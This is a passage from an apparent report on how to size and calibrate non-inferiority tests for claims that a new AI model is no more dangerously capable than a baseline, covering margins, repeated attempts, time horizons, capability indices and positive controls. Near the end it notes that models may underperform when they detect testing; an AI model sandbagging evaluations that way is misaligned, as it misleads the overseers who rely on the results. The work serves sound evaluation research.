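Whether the margin is set as a difference or a ratio can change the verdict. Quartagno and colleagues describe ISAR-SAFE, a trial comparing two lengths of drug treatment for heart patients, in which far fewer patients than expected had a bad outcome. The result was well within the margin, which was set as a difference, but it was also compatible with a threefold increase in risk, so the investigators did not claim non-inferiority. The same conflict can arise in a trial of AI uplift if few people in the control group succeed.

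### Margins that vary with the baseline

Evaluators often have to choose a margin before they know the baseline rate. For example, nobody may have given the test to people with only the internet yet, or the best open-weight model may be too new to have been tested. If the baseline turns out to be 30% instead of the expected 5%, a margin that looked sensible may be too strict, too loose or impossible to confirm with the planned number of participants.

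Quartagno and colleagues propose fixing a curve in advance instead of a single number. Their "non-inferiority frontier" gives the largest acceptable rate for every possible baseline rate. A fixed difference and a fixed ratio are both frontiers, though investigators who use them rarely think of them that way. With a fixed arcsine difference, the frontier is:

highest acceptable rate = sin²(arcsin √p + h/2)

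Their main example is OVIVA, a trial of whether antibiotic tablets work as well as intravenous antibiotics for bone and joint infections. The investigators expected treatment to fail in 5% of patients on intravenous drugs and would accept up to 10% on tablets. The failure rate across all patients turned out to be 12.5%. Taking that as the baseline, the original margin could mean three different limits:

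| Frontier | Highest acceptable failure rate at a baseline of 12.5% |
|---|---|
| Fixed difference of 5 points | 17.5% |
| Fixed arcsine difference | 19.5% |
| Fixed ratio of 2 | 25% |

The investigators chose 20%, close to the arcsine figure. Quartagno and colleagues take this as a sign that the arcsine frontier often matches what clinicians would choose. But a single trial is weak evidence, and they acknowledge that the curve doesn't come from clinical reasoning.

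The statistical advantage of an arcsine margin is that power depends little on the baseline pass rate. A developer who expects a baseline of 10% needs about 445 items per model for 80% power to confirm a margin of 5 percentage points when the two models are equally good. If the baseline is really 50%, chance variation is larger and the power falls to about 44%. With an arcsine margin of 0.15, the developer needs about 550 items per model, but the power stays near 80% at either baseline. Quartagno and colleagues therefore also call this the "power-stabilising" frontier.

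The scale affects how many people a trial needs, even when the forecast is right. Quartagno and colleagues calculate that a trial to rule out a rise from 5% to 10%, with 90% power and the regulators' stricter error rate, needs 400 people per group on the difference scale, 568 on the arcsine scale and 832 on the ratio scale. A developer could run a smaller test by choosing the difference scale, which is another reason to ask for a justification based on the threat.

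A varying margin adds a source of error, because the evaluator has to read the limit off the curve using the observed baseline rate. If the baseline group does unusually well by luck, the observed gain shrinks and the permitted gain grows, and both changes make a pass more likely. In simulations by Quartagno and colleagues, adjusting a difference margin this way raised the false-pass rate from the intended 2.5% to just over 3.5% for most baselines, and to between 4% and 5% for some very low ones. Testing at the 1% level brought the rate back to about 2.5% or below but reduced power. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* gives the same warning about the margins it recalculated retrospectively. The evaluator can also run the test on the arcsine scale, where the margin stays constant, and then convert the limit to a pass rate for readers.

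The curve doesn't have to follow a formula. *The Smooth Away From Expected (SAFE) non-inferiority frontier* describes D3, a trial of HIV treatment whose investigators rejected the arcsine frontier because it would have required a 32% larger sample. They consulted clinicians and chose a margin of 5 points if the virus returned in 1% of the control group, 8 points if it returned in 5%, and 10 points if it returned in 9% or more.

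An AI developer could ask experts for a few points on a curve in the same way, but these numbers would be poorly suited to dangerous capabilities. At a baseline of 1%, they allow a sixfold increase. That may be acceptable when doctors are monitoring patients and can change the treatment, but hardly when the event is a successful attack. A frontier for rare attacks should probably follow a ratio at low baselines and switch to a stricter limit once the ratio would allow too large an increase.

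### Repeated attempts

Pass rates usually describe a single attempt, but an attacker may be able to try again. Suppose the baseline model succeeds in 1% of attempts and the new model in 2%. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k:

| Attempts | Baseline model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 8.7 points |
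| 100 | 63.4% | 86.7% | 23.3 points |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.01 points |

A rise in the single-attempt success rate from 1% to 2% would pass every margin in points used so far, but it raises the chance of success over 100 attempts by 23 points. The evaluator should therefore set the margin on the chance of success over as many attempts as an attacker could realistically make. If that chance may rise by at most 5 points over 100 attempts, the single-attempt rate may rise only from 1% to about 1.15%.

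At 1,000 attempts the difference disappears, because both models almost certainly succeed. But the new model needs only 50 attempts on average, instead of 100. If attempts cost money or risk discovery, a margin on the number of attempts needed would be more informative than a margin on the chance of eventual success.

The number of attempts to assume depends on the attack. Software can try to break into a network thousands of times, at least until somebody notices. A person trying to grow a pathogen may manage only a few attempts a year, because each uses up materials and takes weeks. The attacker also has to be able to recognise a success. If only one of a hundred AI-written protocols works, the set is of limited use to somebody who would have to test them all in a laboratory.

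If every success does harm, as with scams, the number of successes matters more than the chance of getting at least one. The new model doubles that number whether there are 10 attempts or 1,000, so a ratio margin gives the same result in both cases.

The formula fails if attempts are not independent, and on real tasks they often aren't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an independent 50% chance on every task, it would solve almost all of them within ten attempts. But if it can never do the tasks it always failed, no number of attempts will take it much past two thirds.

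Two models with the same average pass rate can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker. After 100 attempts at each task, a model that always solves the same 2% of tasks still scores 2%, while a model with a 2% chance on every task reaches 87%. The average single-attempt rate is the same for both, so evaluators need to let each model try each task many times and compare how many tasks it solves at least once.

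### Task length as a unit

Some researchers have tried to replace the pass rate with a measure that has a unit. METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a skilled person and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

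*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes a similar method for tasks sorted into levels of difficulty. Evaluators plot the success rate at each level and find where it crosses a preset rate, such as 10%. The right rate again depends on the number of attempts, since a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Task length is measured in minutes, but difficulty levels have no such unit. The step from level 3 to level 4 may be much larger than the step from level 2 to level 3, so a margin of one level has no fixed size.

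Because horizons have grown roughly exponentially, a margin is best stated as a ratio of task lengths. METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days since 2023, a little over four months. If the horizon doubles every four months, one month of progress multiplies it by 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. A developer who tolerates one month of progress would therefore accept a rise in the horizon from 320 to 381 minutes.

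METR's published estimates are much less precise than that. In January 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes, which spans more than eight months of progress. (These figures predate a correction that METR made to its method in March.) The problem grows as models improve, because few tasks are hard enough to defeat them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a METR update from November, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

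METR faced this question in practice when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already judged that further incremental development beyond GPT-5 was very unlikely to enable certain threats without a dramatic break in the trend, and it wanted to know whether the new model was such a "low-risk incremental improvement". On the tasks METR used at the time, GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes, a ratio of 1.25. If we treat the two published intervals as independent, the upper bound on the ratio is about 3.1, or six and a half months of progress, so the comparison could not have met a margin of one month.

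That calculation is too pessimistic, because both models attempted largely the same tasks. Much of METR's uncertainty is about whether its tasks are typical. If they are unusually easy, both horizons will be too long, and part of the error cancels out in the ratio. An analyst can account for this by drawing a random sample of the tasks (with repeats allowed), calculating both models' horizons from that sample, recording the ratio, and repeating the process thousands of times. The upper bound is the value that 95% of the ratios fall below.

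METR's checks suggest how much it can help to compare scores task by task. METR ran five models on the same tasks with two sets of evaluation software. The horizon of o3, an OpenAI model, was 94 minutes with the old software (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes with the new (39 to 150). These intervals mostly overlap, but the task-by-task comparison showed that o3 did significantly better with the old software.

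Pairing can't remove every source of error, though. In the same check, the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, a factor of 1.34, even though the model and the tasks hadn't changed. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% but its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by only 11%. That reduced Claude Opus 4.5's lead from a factor of 2.1 to 1.5, equivalent to a drop from about four months of progress to a little over two. If two models had identical estimates, with independent errors each as large as Claude Opus 4.5's, pairing would have to remove about four fifths of the error in their ratio before an evaluator could confirm a margin of 1.19.

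The unit also has weaknesses. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely changes between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A factor of 1.19 may therefore be a trivial gain in ability for a small model with a horizon of ten minutes, but it is more substantial for a model with a horizon of several hours. In addition, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

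METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a margin on the time horizon is of little use for judging capability in biology. Even within software, the unit may not apply to real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that models manage far shorter tasks inside those companies than on METR's benchmark. If the benchmark exaggerated every horizon by the same factor, the ratio of two horizons would still be correct. But Naam also finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, a ratio measured on the benchmark may overstate the practical gain, which would make the margin stricter than intended.

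### An index of general capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The scale has no natural zero, and Epoch AI chose its units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For a model with index C, the expected score on a benchmark with difficulty D is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise as models improve. The formula has the same form as the one used in item response theory, but applies to whole benchmarks. When two models take the same benchmark, D cancels out and the odds ratio between their expected scores is e^(α × the difference in ECI). A margin in ECI points is therefore equivalent to a margin on the odds ratio, whose size depends on the benchmark's slope.

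Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and in another analysis by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so one month of progress is about 1.2 points. That gain raises a benchmark score of 50% to 59% if α is 0.3, but only to 53% if α is 0.1. An evaluator can use the index to translate a margin from one benchmark to another, which percentage points alone don't allow.

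One month of progress on Epoch's index (1.2 points) roughly matches one month on METR's time-horizon scale. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so 1.2 points would multiply the horizon by about 1.18.

The uncertainty is again larger than a month of progress. Epoch puts Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 (90% interval 158.9 to 164.7) and GPT-5.6 Sol, released two weeks earlier, at 161.1 (158.7 to 164.4). The observed gain of 0.5 points is well within a margin of 1.2. But if the errors were independent, the upper bound on the gain would be about 4.6 points, or nearly four months. Epoch estimates all the models together, so the errors partly overlap and an interval for the difference itself could be narrower, but the two published intervals are not enough to calculate it.

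Evaluators also have to take both values from the same edition of the index. Epoch recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's value can change even if nobody has retested it. Epoch gave Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, an index of 134.9 in an earlier analysis and 140.6 in a later one. This 5.7-point change is almost five times the one-month margin.

A general index can also hide the capability at issue. In Epoch's earlier analysis, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher index than o4-mini at its medium setting (146.2 against 141.9) but solved fewer of the FrontierMath problems (10% against 19%). Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their field, so a model trained to help with attacks could have a modest index and still be more dangerous than one with a higher index. Epoch publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering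 and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index would be a better basis for a claim about hacking, but none of the three would support a claim about pathogens.

### How a margin in months loosens

A margin of "one month of progress" is easy to understand, and the marginal-risk argument described earlier partly supports it if rivals will release an equally capable model within weeks. But it doesn't measure harm, since a month of progress could be trivial at one time and take a model past a dangerous level at another.

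The size of a month also changes. When progress speeds up, the same margin permits a larger gain:

| Measure and period | Pace | Margin of one month |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon, 2019 to 2025 | Doubles every 196 days | Factor of 1.11 |
| METR's time horizon since 2023 | Doubles every 131 days | Factor of 1.18 |
| METR's time horizon since 2024 | Doubles every 89 days | Factor of 1.27 |
| ECI before April 2024 | 8 points a year | 0.7 points |
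| ECI since April 2024 | 15 points a year | 1.25 points |

Both ECI rates come from Epoch AI. On either measure, a developer could have kept its margin at one month throughout and ended up permitting roughly twice the gain. (For the time horizon, the comparison is between logarithms, because the scale is a ratio.)

The margin also depends on whose progress is counted. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that a METR investigation from November 2026 found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the ECI. If Anthropic defined a month by its own recent pace, its margin would be nearly twice as wide as one based on its earlier pace. AI that sped up research would then also widen the margin meant to limit it.

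A developer can express the margin as a month of progress and still keep it fixed by converting it to points once. If the policy defines the margin as "one month of progress at the 2025 rate, which we take to be 1.2 ECI points", the limit stays at 1.2 points when the pace of progress changes, and anyone who wants a wider margin has to argue for it openly.

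## How large and how sensitive the test must be

After choosing a margin, a developer needs a test large enough that chance alone rarely pushes the upper bound over the margin when the two models are equally capable. The test must also be sensitive enough that a more capable model would score higher. The size is easier to determine because it can be calculated with a formula.

### The number of items in a paired test

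Most of the earlier examples gave each model its own set of items, but it is usually cheaper to give both models the same ones. Score each item +1 if only the new model solves it, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. The average of these scores is the difference in pass rates. The share of items scoring +1 or −1 is the discordance rate, and when the models are equally good, the standard deviation of the item scores is the square root of that rate. The test then needs this many items:

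n = ((z for significance + z for power) × √(discordance rate) / margin)²

The z for significance is the number of standard errors between the observed difference and the upper bound, which is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The z for power is 0.84 for 80% power, because an estimate lands less than 0.84 standard errors above the true value 80% of the time. With a discordance rate of 14% and a margin of 2 percentage points:

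n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.374 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,164

Halving the margin quadruples the requirement, so a margin of 1 point needs about 8,656 items. A margin of 3 points needs 962.

Pairing helps because two models tend to succeed on the same items. If they succeeded and failed independently, each with a pass rate of 40%, they would disagree on 48% of items and pairing would not help. In the first example of this report, two equally good models with 200 separate items each had about a 50% chance of meeting a margin of 8 points. If both models had attempted the same 200 items and disagreed on 14% of them, the chance would have been about 92%.

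These figures are based on the optimistic assumption that the new model's true gain is exactly zero, when new models are usually a little better than old ones. If there is a true gain, the test has to distinguish it from the margin, so the formula should use the margin minus the gain instead of the full margin.

| True gain of the new model | Items needed for a 2-point margin |
|---|---|
| −1 point | 960 |
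| 0 | 2,160 |
| +0.5 points | 3,850 |
| +1 point | 8,660 |
| +1.5 points | 34,600 |

A developer who assumes zero gain when sizing the test, and so runs 2,164 items, has only about a 34% chance of confirming the claim if the true gain is 1 point, even though that gain is well within the margin.

### What compressed models reveal about discordance

The 14% comes from Singh's August 2026 preprint on compressed language models, which store their weights less precisely so that they can run on cheaper hardware. Publishers often say that such a model performs as well as the original. Singh used published records of individual answers to make 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. Volunteers made most of the compressed models from originals released in 2023, and the rest were a company's compressed versions of Llama 3.1.

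The median discordance rate was 12%, while the median change in score was 2.2 points, because the items the compressed model lost were largely cancelled out by the items it gained. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models had solved different items. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others.

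The next table gives Singh's typical requirements for a margin of 2 points. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, GSM8K has school maths problems, and MuSR has reasoning puzzles told as stories.

| Benchmark | Median discordance | Items if both models attempt the same ones | Items per model in separate sets | Saving from pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
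| MuSR | 3.4% | 519 | 7,617 | 14.7 times |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 7,233 | 9.7 times |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 2,671 | 2.3 times |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 7,727 | 3.6 times |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 7,722 | 4.2 times |

GPQA needs about a third as many items as MMLU, even though its questions are harder, because the number needed depends on how often the two models disagree, not on question difficulty.

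Most of the published evaluations were too small to show either equivalence at this margin or a significant difference. TOST supported equivalence in 121 of the 1,707 comparisons, and an ordinary test found a significant difference in 390, including 11 of those 121. The other 1,207, or about 70%, showed neither.

None of the 16 published claims that Singh audited had a margin declared in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible". The other six included a number, but it was a result rather than a margin, such as the share of the original score that the compressed model kept. None came with item-by-item results for the tasks in question, so no outsider could run a paired test.

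Five of the 16 claims gave too little information to assess. Of the other eleven, ten rested on enough items for a margin of 2 points, and the eleventh had 1,838 items against an estimated requirement of 2,010. So the evaluations behind these claims were mostly large enough. What their publishers had failed to do was say how large a difference they would call negligible. (Singh had to borrow discordance rates from the other data because no publisher reported one, and warns that 16 claims can't represent the whole field.)

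Singh calls the formula standard planning for TOST when the true difference is zero, but it fits a single one-sided test and so gives too few items. TOST requires two tests to pass, and chance can make either one fail. To keep the total risk of failure at 20%, each test may fail only 10% of the time, so the z for power should be 1.28 instead of 0.84. This raises the requirement for MMLU from 2,164 items to about 3,000. With 2,164 items, TOST would have about 60% power. In the appendix on the method, Singh justifies the 1.645 but doesn't discuss the 0.84.

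The figure of 2,164 items is correct for the claim that a new model is no more capable than a baseline, because only an increase matters. Showing equivalence in both directions requires about 39% more items than Singh's tables list.

The 14% rate may not hold for other comparisons. Compression leaves a model mostly unchanged, so two generations of a model will probably disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy. Even two compressed versions of the same small model disagreed on 29% of the GSM8K items in one of Singh's experiments. An evaluator should therefore measure discordance in a pilot and plan for a rate near the top of the plausible range. If two models disagree on 28 of 200 pilot items, the observed rate is 14%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19.5%, which would require about 3,000 items.

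### Related items, repeated runs and scoring

The formula assumes that every item provides independent evidence. Developers often break this assumption when they enlarge a test by rewording existing items. If a model can solve a problem about one virus, it can probably solve the same problem about a similar virus.

Suppose a test of about 2,164 items is made from 216 problems with ten versions each. To correct for the overlap between versions, the developer has to multiply the required number of items by 1 + (10 − 1) × r, where r is the correlation between the item scores (+1, 0 or −1) of two versions of the same problem. If r is 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the test carries as much information as 773 unrelated items and the developer would need about 6,060 items. If r were 1, the ten versions would give no more information than one. The analysis also has to allow for the overlap, for instance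 by resampling whole problems instead of single items, or the upper bound will be too low.

A model's answers can also change from one run to the next. This adds to the discordance rate, because even two copies of the same model will disagree on items that they solve only some of the time. Averaging several runs per item removes part of this noise. Suppose that 10 points of a 14% discordance rate come from run-to-run variation and 4 points from lasting differences in which items the models can solve. If each model attempts every item k times, the formula uses 0.04 + 0.10/k in place of the discordance rate:

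| Runs per item | Items needed for a 2-point margin | Total attempts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,160 | 2,160 |
| 2 | 1,390 | 2,780 |
| 5 | 930 | 4,640 |
| 10 | 770 | 7,730 |

Running the model several times on each item reduces the number of items needed but increases the total number of attempts. This makes sense when experts have to write each item by hand and running the model is cheap. However many runs are used, the test still needs at least about 620 items, because repeated runs don't remove the lasting differences between items.

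Some variation doesn't shrink when an evaluator adds test items. Singh compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both use a small sample of text to decide how to round a model's weights. Singh drew five samples from the same source, gave both methods the same sample each time, and compared them on four models and two benchmarks. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the sample.

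For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the gap between GPTQ and AWQ varied across the five samples, from 4.7 points in favour of AWQ to 1.8 points in favour of GPTQ. Each test had 14,042 items, so the standard error from the choice of items was only about 0.4 points. With a margin of 2 points, the claim that GPTQ is no better than AWQ would have passed with four of the samples and narrowly failed with the fifth. An evaluator who tried only one sample would have reported a narrow confidence interval without seeing how much the result varied between samples.

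Scoring can cause even larger changes. Singh scored one model's answers to 1,000 GSM8K problems with two filters that come with the same evaluation software. The stricter filter gave 23.2%, and the more lenient one gave 56.6%. The strict filter had rejected many correct answers because the model wrote a dollar sign before the number. In a smaller experiment, switching off the standard chat formatting lowered the same model's GSM8K score by 10 points and raised its MMLU score by 4.5.

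Both models therefore need the same scoring rules and settings, but that may not be enough. If only the new model writes dollar signs, a strict filter applied to both will hide its gains. Evaluators can catch this by reading a sample of each model's answers that were marked wrong.

### When the noise is larger than the margin

Suppose a benchmark has only 500 items, the discordance rate is 14% and the margin is 2 points. The upper bound is then about 2.8 points above the observed difference, so the new model can pass only if it scores at least about 0.8 points lower than the baseline. A new model exactly as capable as the baseline would pass about a third of the time.

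The developer can enlarge the test or withhold the claim. How to enlarge the test depends on the source of the noise. More items reduce the error from sampling items, and more runs reduce the error from randomness in the model's answers. If the result depends on the prompt or the software, the evaluator needs to try several prompts or set-ups, chosen before seeing the scores, and include the variation between them in the interval.

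Singh also allows the developer to widen the margin and report the new one. This can be reasonable for a compressed model, because a buyer who reads "within 4 points" can decide whether a loss of 4 points matters. Widening makes no sense for a margin derived from harm, because a developer with a smaller test would get a wider margin (about 4.2 points for these 500 items, at 80% power). A developer that can't enlarge the test can still publish the difference and its interval without claiming that the new model is no more capable, which Singh also accepts.

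Adding easy items that both models always solve lowers the discordance rate but not the number of informative items a developer needs. Doubling a test this way cuts the discordance rate from 14% to 7%, and with a margin of 2 points the formula then gives only 1,082 items. But the easy items also halve any gain, so the margin has to fall to 1 point to mean the same thing. The test then needs 4,328 items, of which only 2,164 are informative, the same number as before.

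### Rare successes

The usual formulas stop working when a model almost never succeeds. If both models fail all 60 tasks in the test, the observed discordance rate is zero and the standard confidence interval has zero width, so the new model would appear to satisfy any margin.

An exact calculation avoids this. If the new model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails all 60 independent attempts is (1 − p)^60. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%, which is the upper bound. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation.) The new model can't beat the baseline by more than its own success rate, so 60 failures are just enough to support a margin of 5 points. A margin of 3 points needs 99 failures in a row.

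Even a 5-point margin may be far too generous for a serious attack. If the baseline's true rate is 0.1%, the new model could succeed 49 times as often and still have a success rate within the bound. Much smaller limits require much larger tests:

| Success rate to rule out | Attempts needed, all of them failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same arithmetic to work out how much evidence a clean result provides. A model that produces nothing harmful on 520 prompts provides good evidence about common failures, because that result is about 14 times as likely if the model's true rate of harmful answers is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%. The result provides almost no evidence about rare failures, because it is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%. Kaur concludes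 that below some rate, developers cannot certify a model with any fixed set of prompts of practical size and need other kinds of evidence.

A rule that allows no successes at all is also hard for a safe model to meet. If the limit is 5% and the model's true rate is 1%, there is still a 45% chance of at least one success in 59 attempts. A longer test can tolerate a few successes and keep the same 5% risk of passing a model whose true rate is at the limit:

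| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treated claims that a capability is absent as tests of this kind in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. The evaluator states a threshold for the success rate, counts the successes in a number of independent trials, and checks whether the data rule out a rate at or above the threshold. They derived exact tests and power curves, along with corrections for testing several capabilities at once. They also applied the method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of a missing capability had too little power for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

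Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, which can stop early. After each attempt, the evaluator calculates how many times as likely the results so far are under a low success rate as under the threshold rate. With a threshold of 5%, a low rate of 1%, a 5% risk of a false pass and 80% power, the standard version accepts the claim once this ratio reaches 16, which takes 68 failures in a row. Each success adds 39 failures to the requirement, and too many successes end the test without support for the claim. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent, which saves a considerable amount when each trial is an expensive simulated attack. The evaluator has to follow the stopping rule, however, because stopping whenever the results look good will pass too many dangerous models.

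Claiming that a model stays below a fixed threshold is different from claiming that it stays within a margin of a baseline model, but supporting either claim takes much the same evidence when both models almost always fail.

### When a test can't show a difference

Random noise widens the confidence interval, which makes it harder to support the claim that the model is no more capable than the baseline. A test that is bad at revealing capability makes that claim easier to support, even when it is false, because the test shrinks the measured difference between the models while leaving the interval narrow. Reversing the burden of proof therefore protects against tests that are too small, but not against insensitive tests.

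Suppose the new model can solve 60% of a set of 4,000 problems and the baseline can solve 40% of another 4,000. A fault in the evaluation software makes both models fail 70% of the problems regardless of their answers, so their scores fall to 18% and 12%. The observed gain is 6 points, with an upper bound of about 7.3, so the new model meets a margin of 8 points even though its true gain is 20. Adding more problems would not correct this error, because it would only narrow the interval around 6 points.

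Drug regulators call the property this test lacks "assay sensitivity". EFSPI (2024) quotes the definition in the ICH E10 guideline as "the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment". The US notice announcing the draft guideline, published by GovInfo, calls this particularly important in equivalence and non-inferiority trials. Finding that one drug is better than another demonstrates a trial's sensitivity, but finding that two drugs are alike does not, because the result would have been the same if the patients had never taken their pills.

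AI evaluations can lose sensitivity if the items are so easy that both models score near 100%, or so hard that both score near zero. For example, in the simulated networks that OpenAI used to assess gpt-oss, every model scored zero without hints. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) makes the same point with a theoretical model. When it assumes that tests rarely detect dangers above a certain level, estimates fall further below an AI model's true capability as that capability rises above that level.

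Poor elicitation, meaning too little effort to get a model's best performance, has a similar effect. An evaluator might allow too little time, leave out a tool, or use prompts written for the older model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives advice on comparing a new model with one that developers have already judged safe. It recommends using the same prompting techniques for both, checking that neither has seen the test items in training, varying the prompts over several runs, and finding out whether low scores come from refusals. It also recommends replacing benchmarks that no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones.

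Each model should get the set-up that brings out its best performance, within the same limits on time, tools and cost. Using the same set-up for both isn't enough, because a poor one can hold both back equally. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a new ability, such as operating a computer, may need its own assessment even if the model scores lower on the usual benchmarks.

Kaur offers a useful way to think about sensitivity. Suppose, using invented rates, that a testing procedure draws out harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails on a new model, that result is nine times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If the procedure instead succeeded against 90% of both, a failure would be equally likely for either kind and wouldn't help tell them apart. A developer therefore can't defend a test by pointing out how often it has found problems, because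 the test also has to give different results for models that really differ.

### A known stronger model as a check

An evaluator can check the test's sensitivity by including a positive control, a model already known to be more capable than the baseline. The evaluator runs it on the same items with the same tools and scoring, and requires the lower bound on its lead over the baseline to be above zero. If the stronger model doesn't meet this requirement, the test can't support the claim that the new model is no more capable than the baseline, however narrow the new model's interval is.

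The control should be only moderately stronger than the baseline, ideally by about the size of the margin, because a test that separates the baseline from a far better model may still miss a gain that small. A test sized for a one-sided claim is about large enough to detect such a gain. With 14% discordance, 2,164 items give 80% power both to rule out a gain of 2 points or more when there is no gain and to detect a 2-point gain when there is one.

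If the new model is the most capable available, the evaluator has no stronger model to test. The evaluator could instead give the baseline extra help, such as hints or a better tool, and check that its score rises. Human experts can also show whether a higher score is possible. Neither check is as good as a stronger model, since hints may help with different items than greater ability would.

In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) ran a comparison that works partly as a control. They tested whether a cheaper model with extra software could match a reasoning model that used one long prompt. The models had to turn written instructions for routing customer enquiries into a program that a contact centre could run. All the models attempted the same 635 rules, and an AI judge marked the results. The researchers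 set the margin in advance at 5 points in either direction.

| Model and set-up | Share judged valid | Difference from GPT-5.2 with one long prompt | 90% interval | Equivalent at 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat with the full system | 80.6% | +0.8 | −2.0 to +3.6 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 in its best set-up | 71.5% | −8.4 | −11.8 to −4.9 | No |

Iyer and colleagues argue that rejecting GPT-4.1 shows that their test doesn't approve everything. They are right, but the rejection alone is weak evidence that the test is sensitive, since a very noisy test would also fail to show equivalence. The interval for GPT-4.1 is stronger evidence because it lies entirely below zero, so the test did detect that the model was worse.

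A claim about dangerous capability needs a stronger model as its control, not a weaker one, because a test that is too easy can separate a weak model from a good one and still fail to separate a good one from an excellent one. The study happens to include a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 88.8%, 8.2 points above GPT-5.3-chat's best result, so the test could detect ability above GPT-5.3-chat's level. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge and might favour its own work, but a separate check that compared each program's conditions with the correct ones also put it ahead, by 88.0% to 82.2% when both models used the full system.

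On that separate check, GPT-5.3-chat scored 82.2%, 5 points below the 87.2% that GPT-5.2 scored with one long prompt, so the two could not have counted as equivalent at a margin of 5 points. Iyer and colleagues note that exact matching can penalise programs that are logically correct but arranged differently, which may explain part of the gap. The main result and the separate check are both consistent with the one-sided claim that GPT-5.3-chat is no better than GPT-5.2, but the two-sided claim that they are equivalent depends on which measure the reader trusts.

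The interval may also be too narrow. The researchers generated the 635 rules from templates in seven families, and when they resampled whole families, each model's pass rate was uncertain by 15 to 25 points either way. Pairing removes much of that uncertainty from the difference between two models, but the equivalence test seems to treat the rules as unrelated. Each model also ran only once, which Iyer and colleagues name as the main remaining threat to their estimates.

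A good positive control shows that the test can reveal greater ability in the control model, but not necessarily in the new model, which may need a different prompt or tool to do its best. Models may also underperform when they detect that they are being tested. A developer therefore needs separate evidence that it has drawn out the new model's full ability, such as a record of which set-ups it tried and whether the score was still rising when it stopped.

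## What margins human uplift trials have used

Researchers run human uplift trials to measure how much an AI model helps people, which testing the model on its own can't show. One group attempts a task with only the internet, and another group also has the model. Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so most trials have been small. Few organisers decided in advance how much uplift would matter, and the developers who did set a threshold compared it with the observed uplift instead of the upper bound on uplift.

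### Early trials without a threshold

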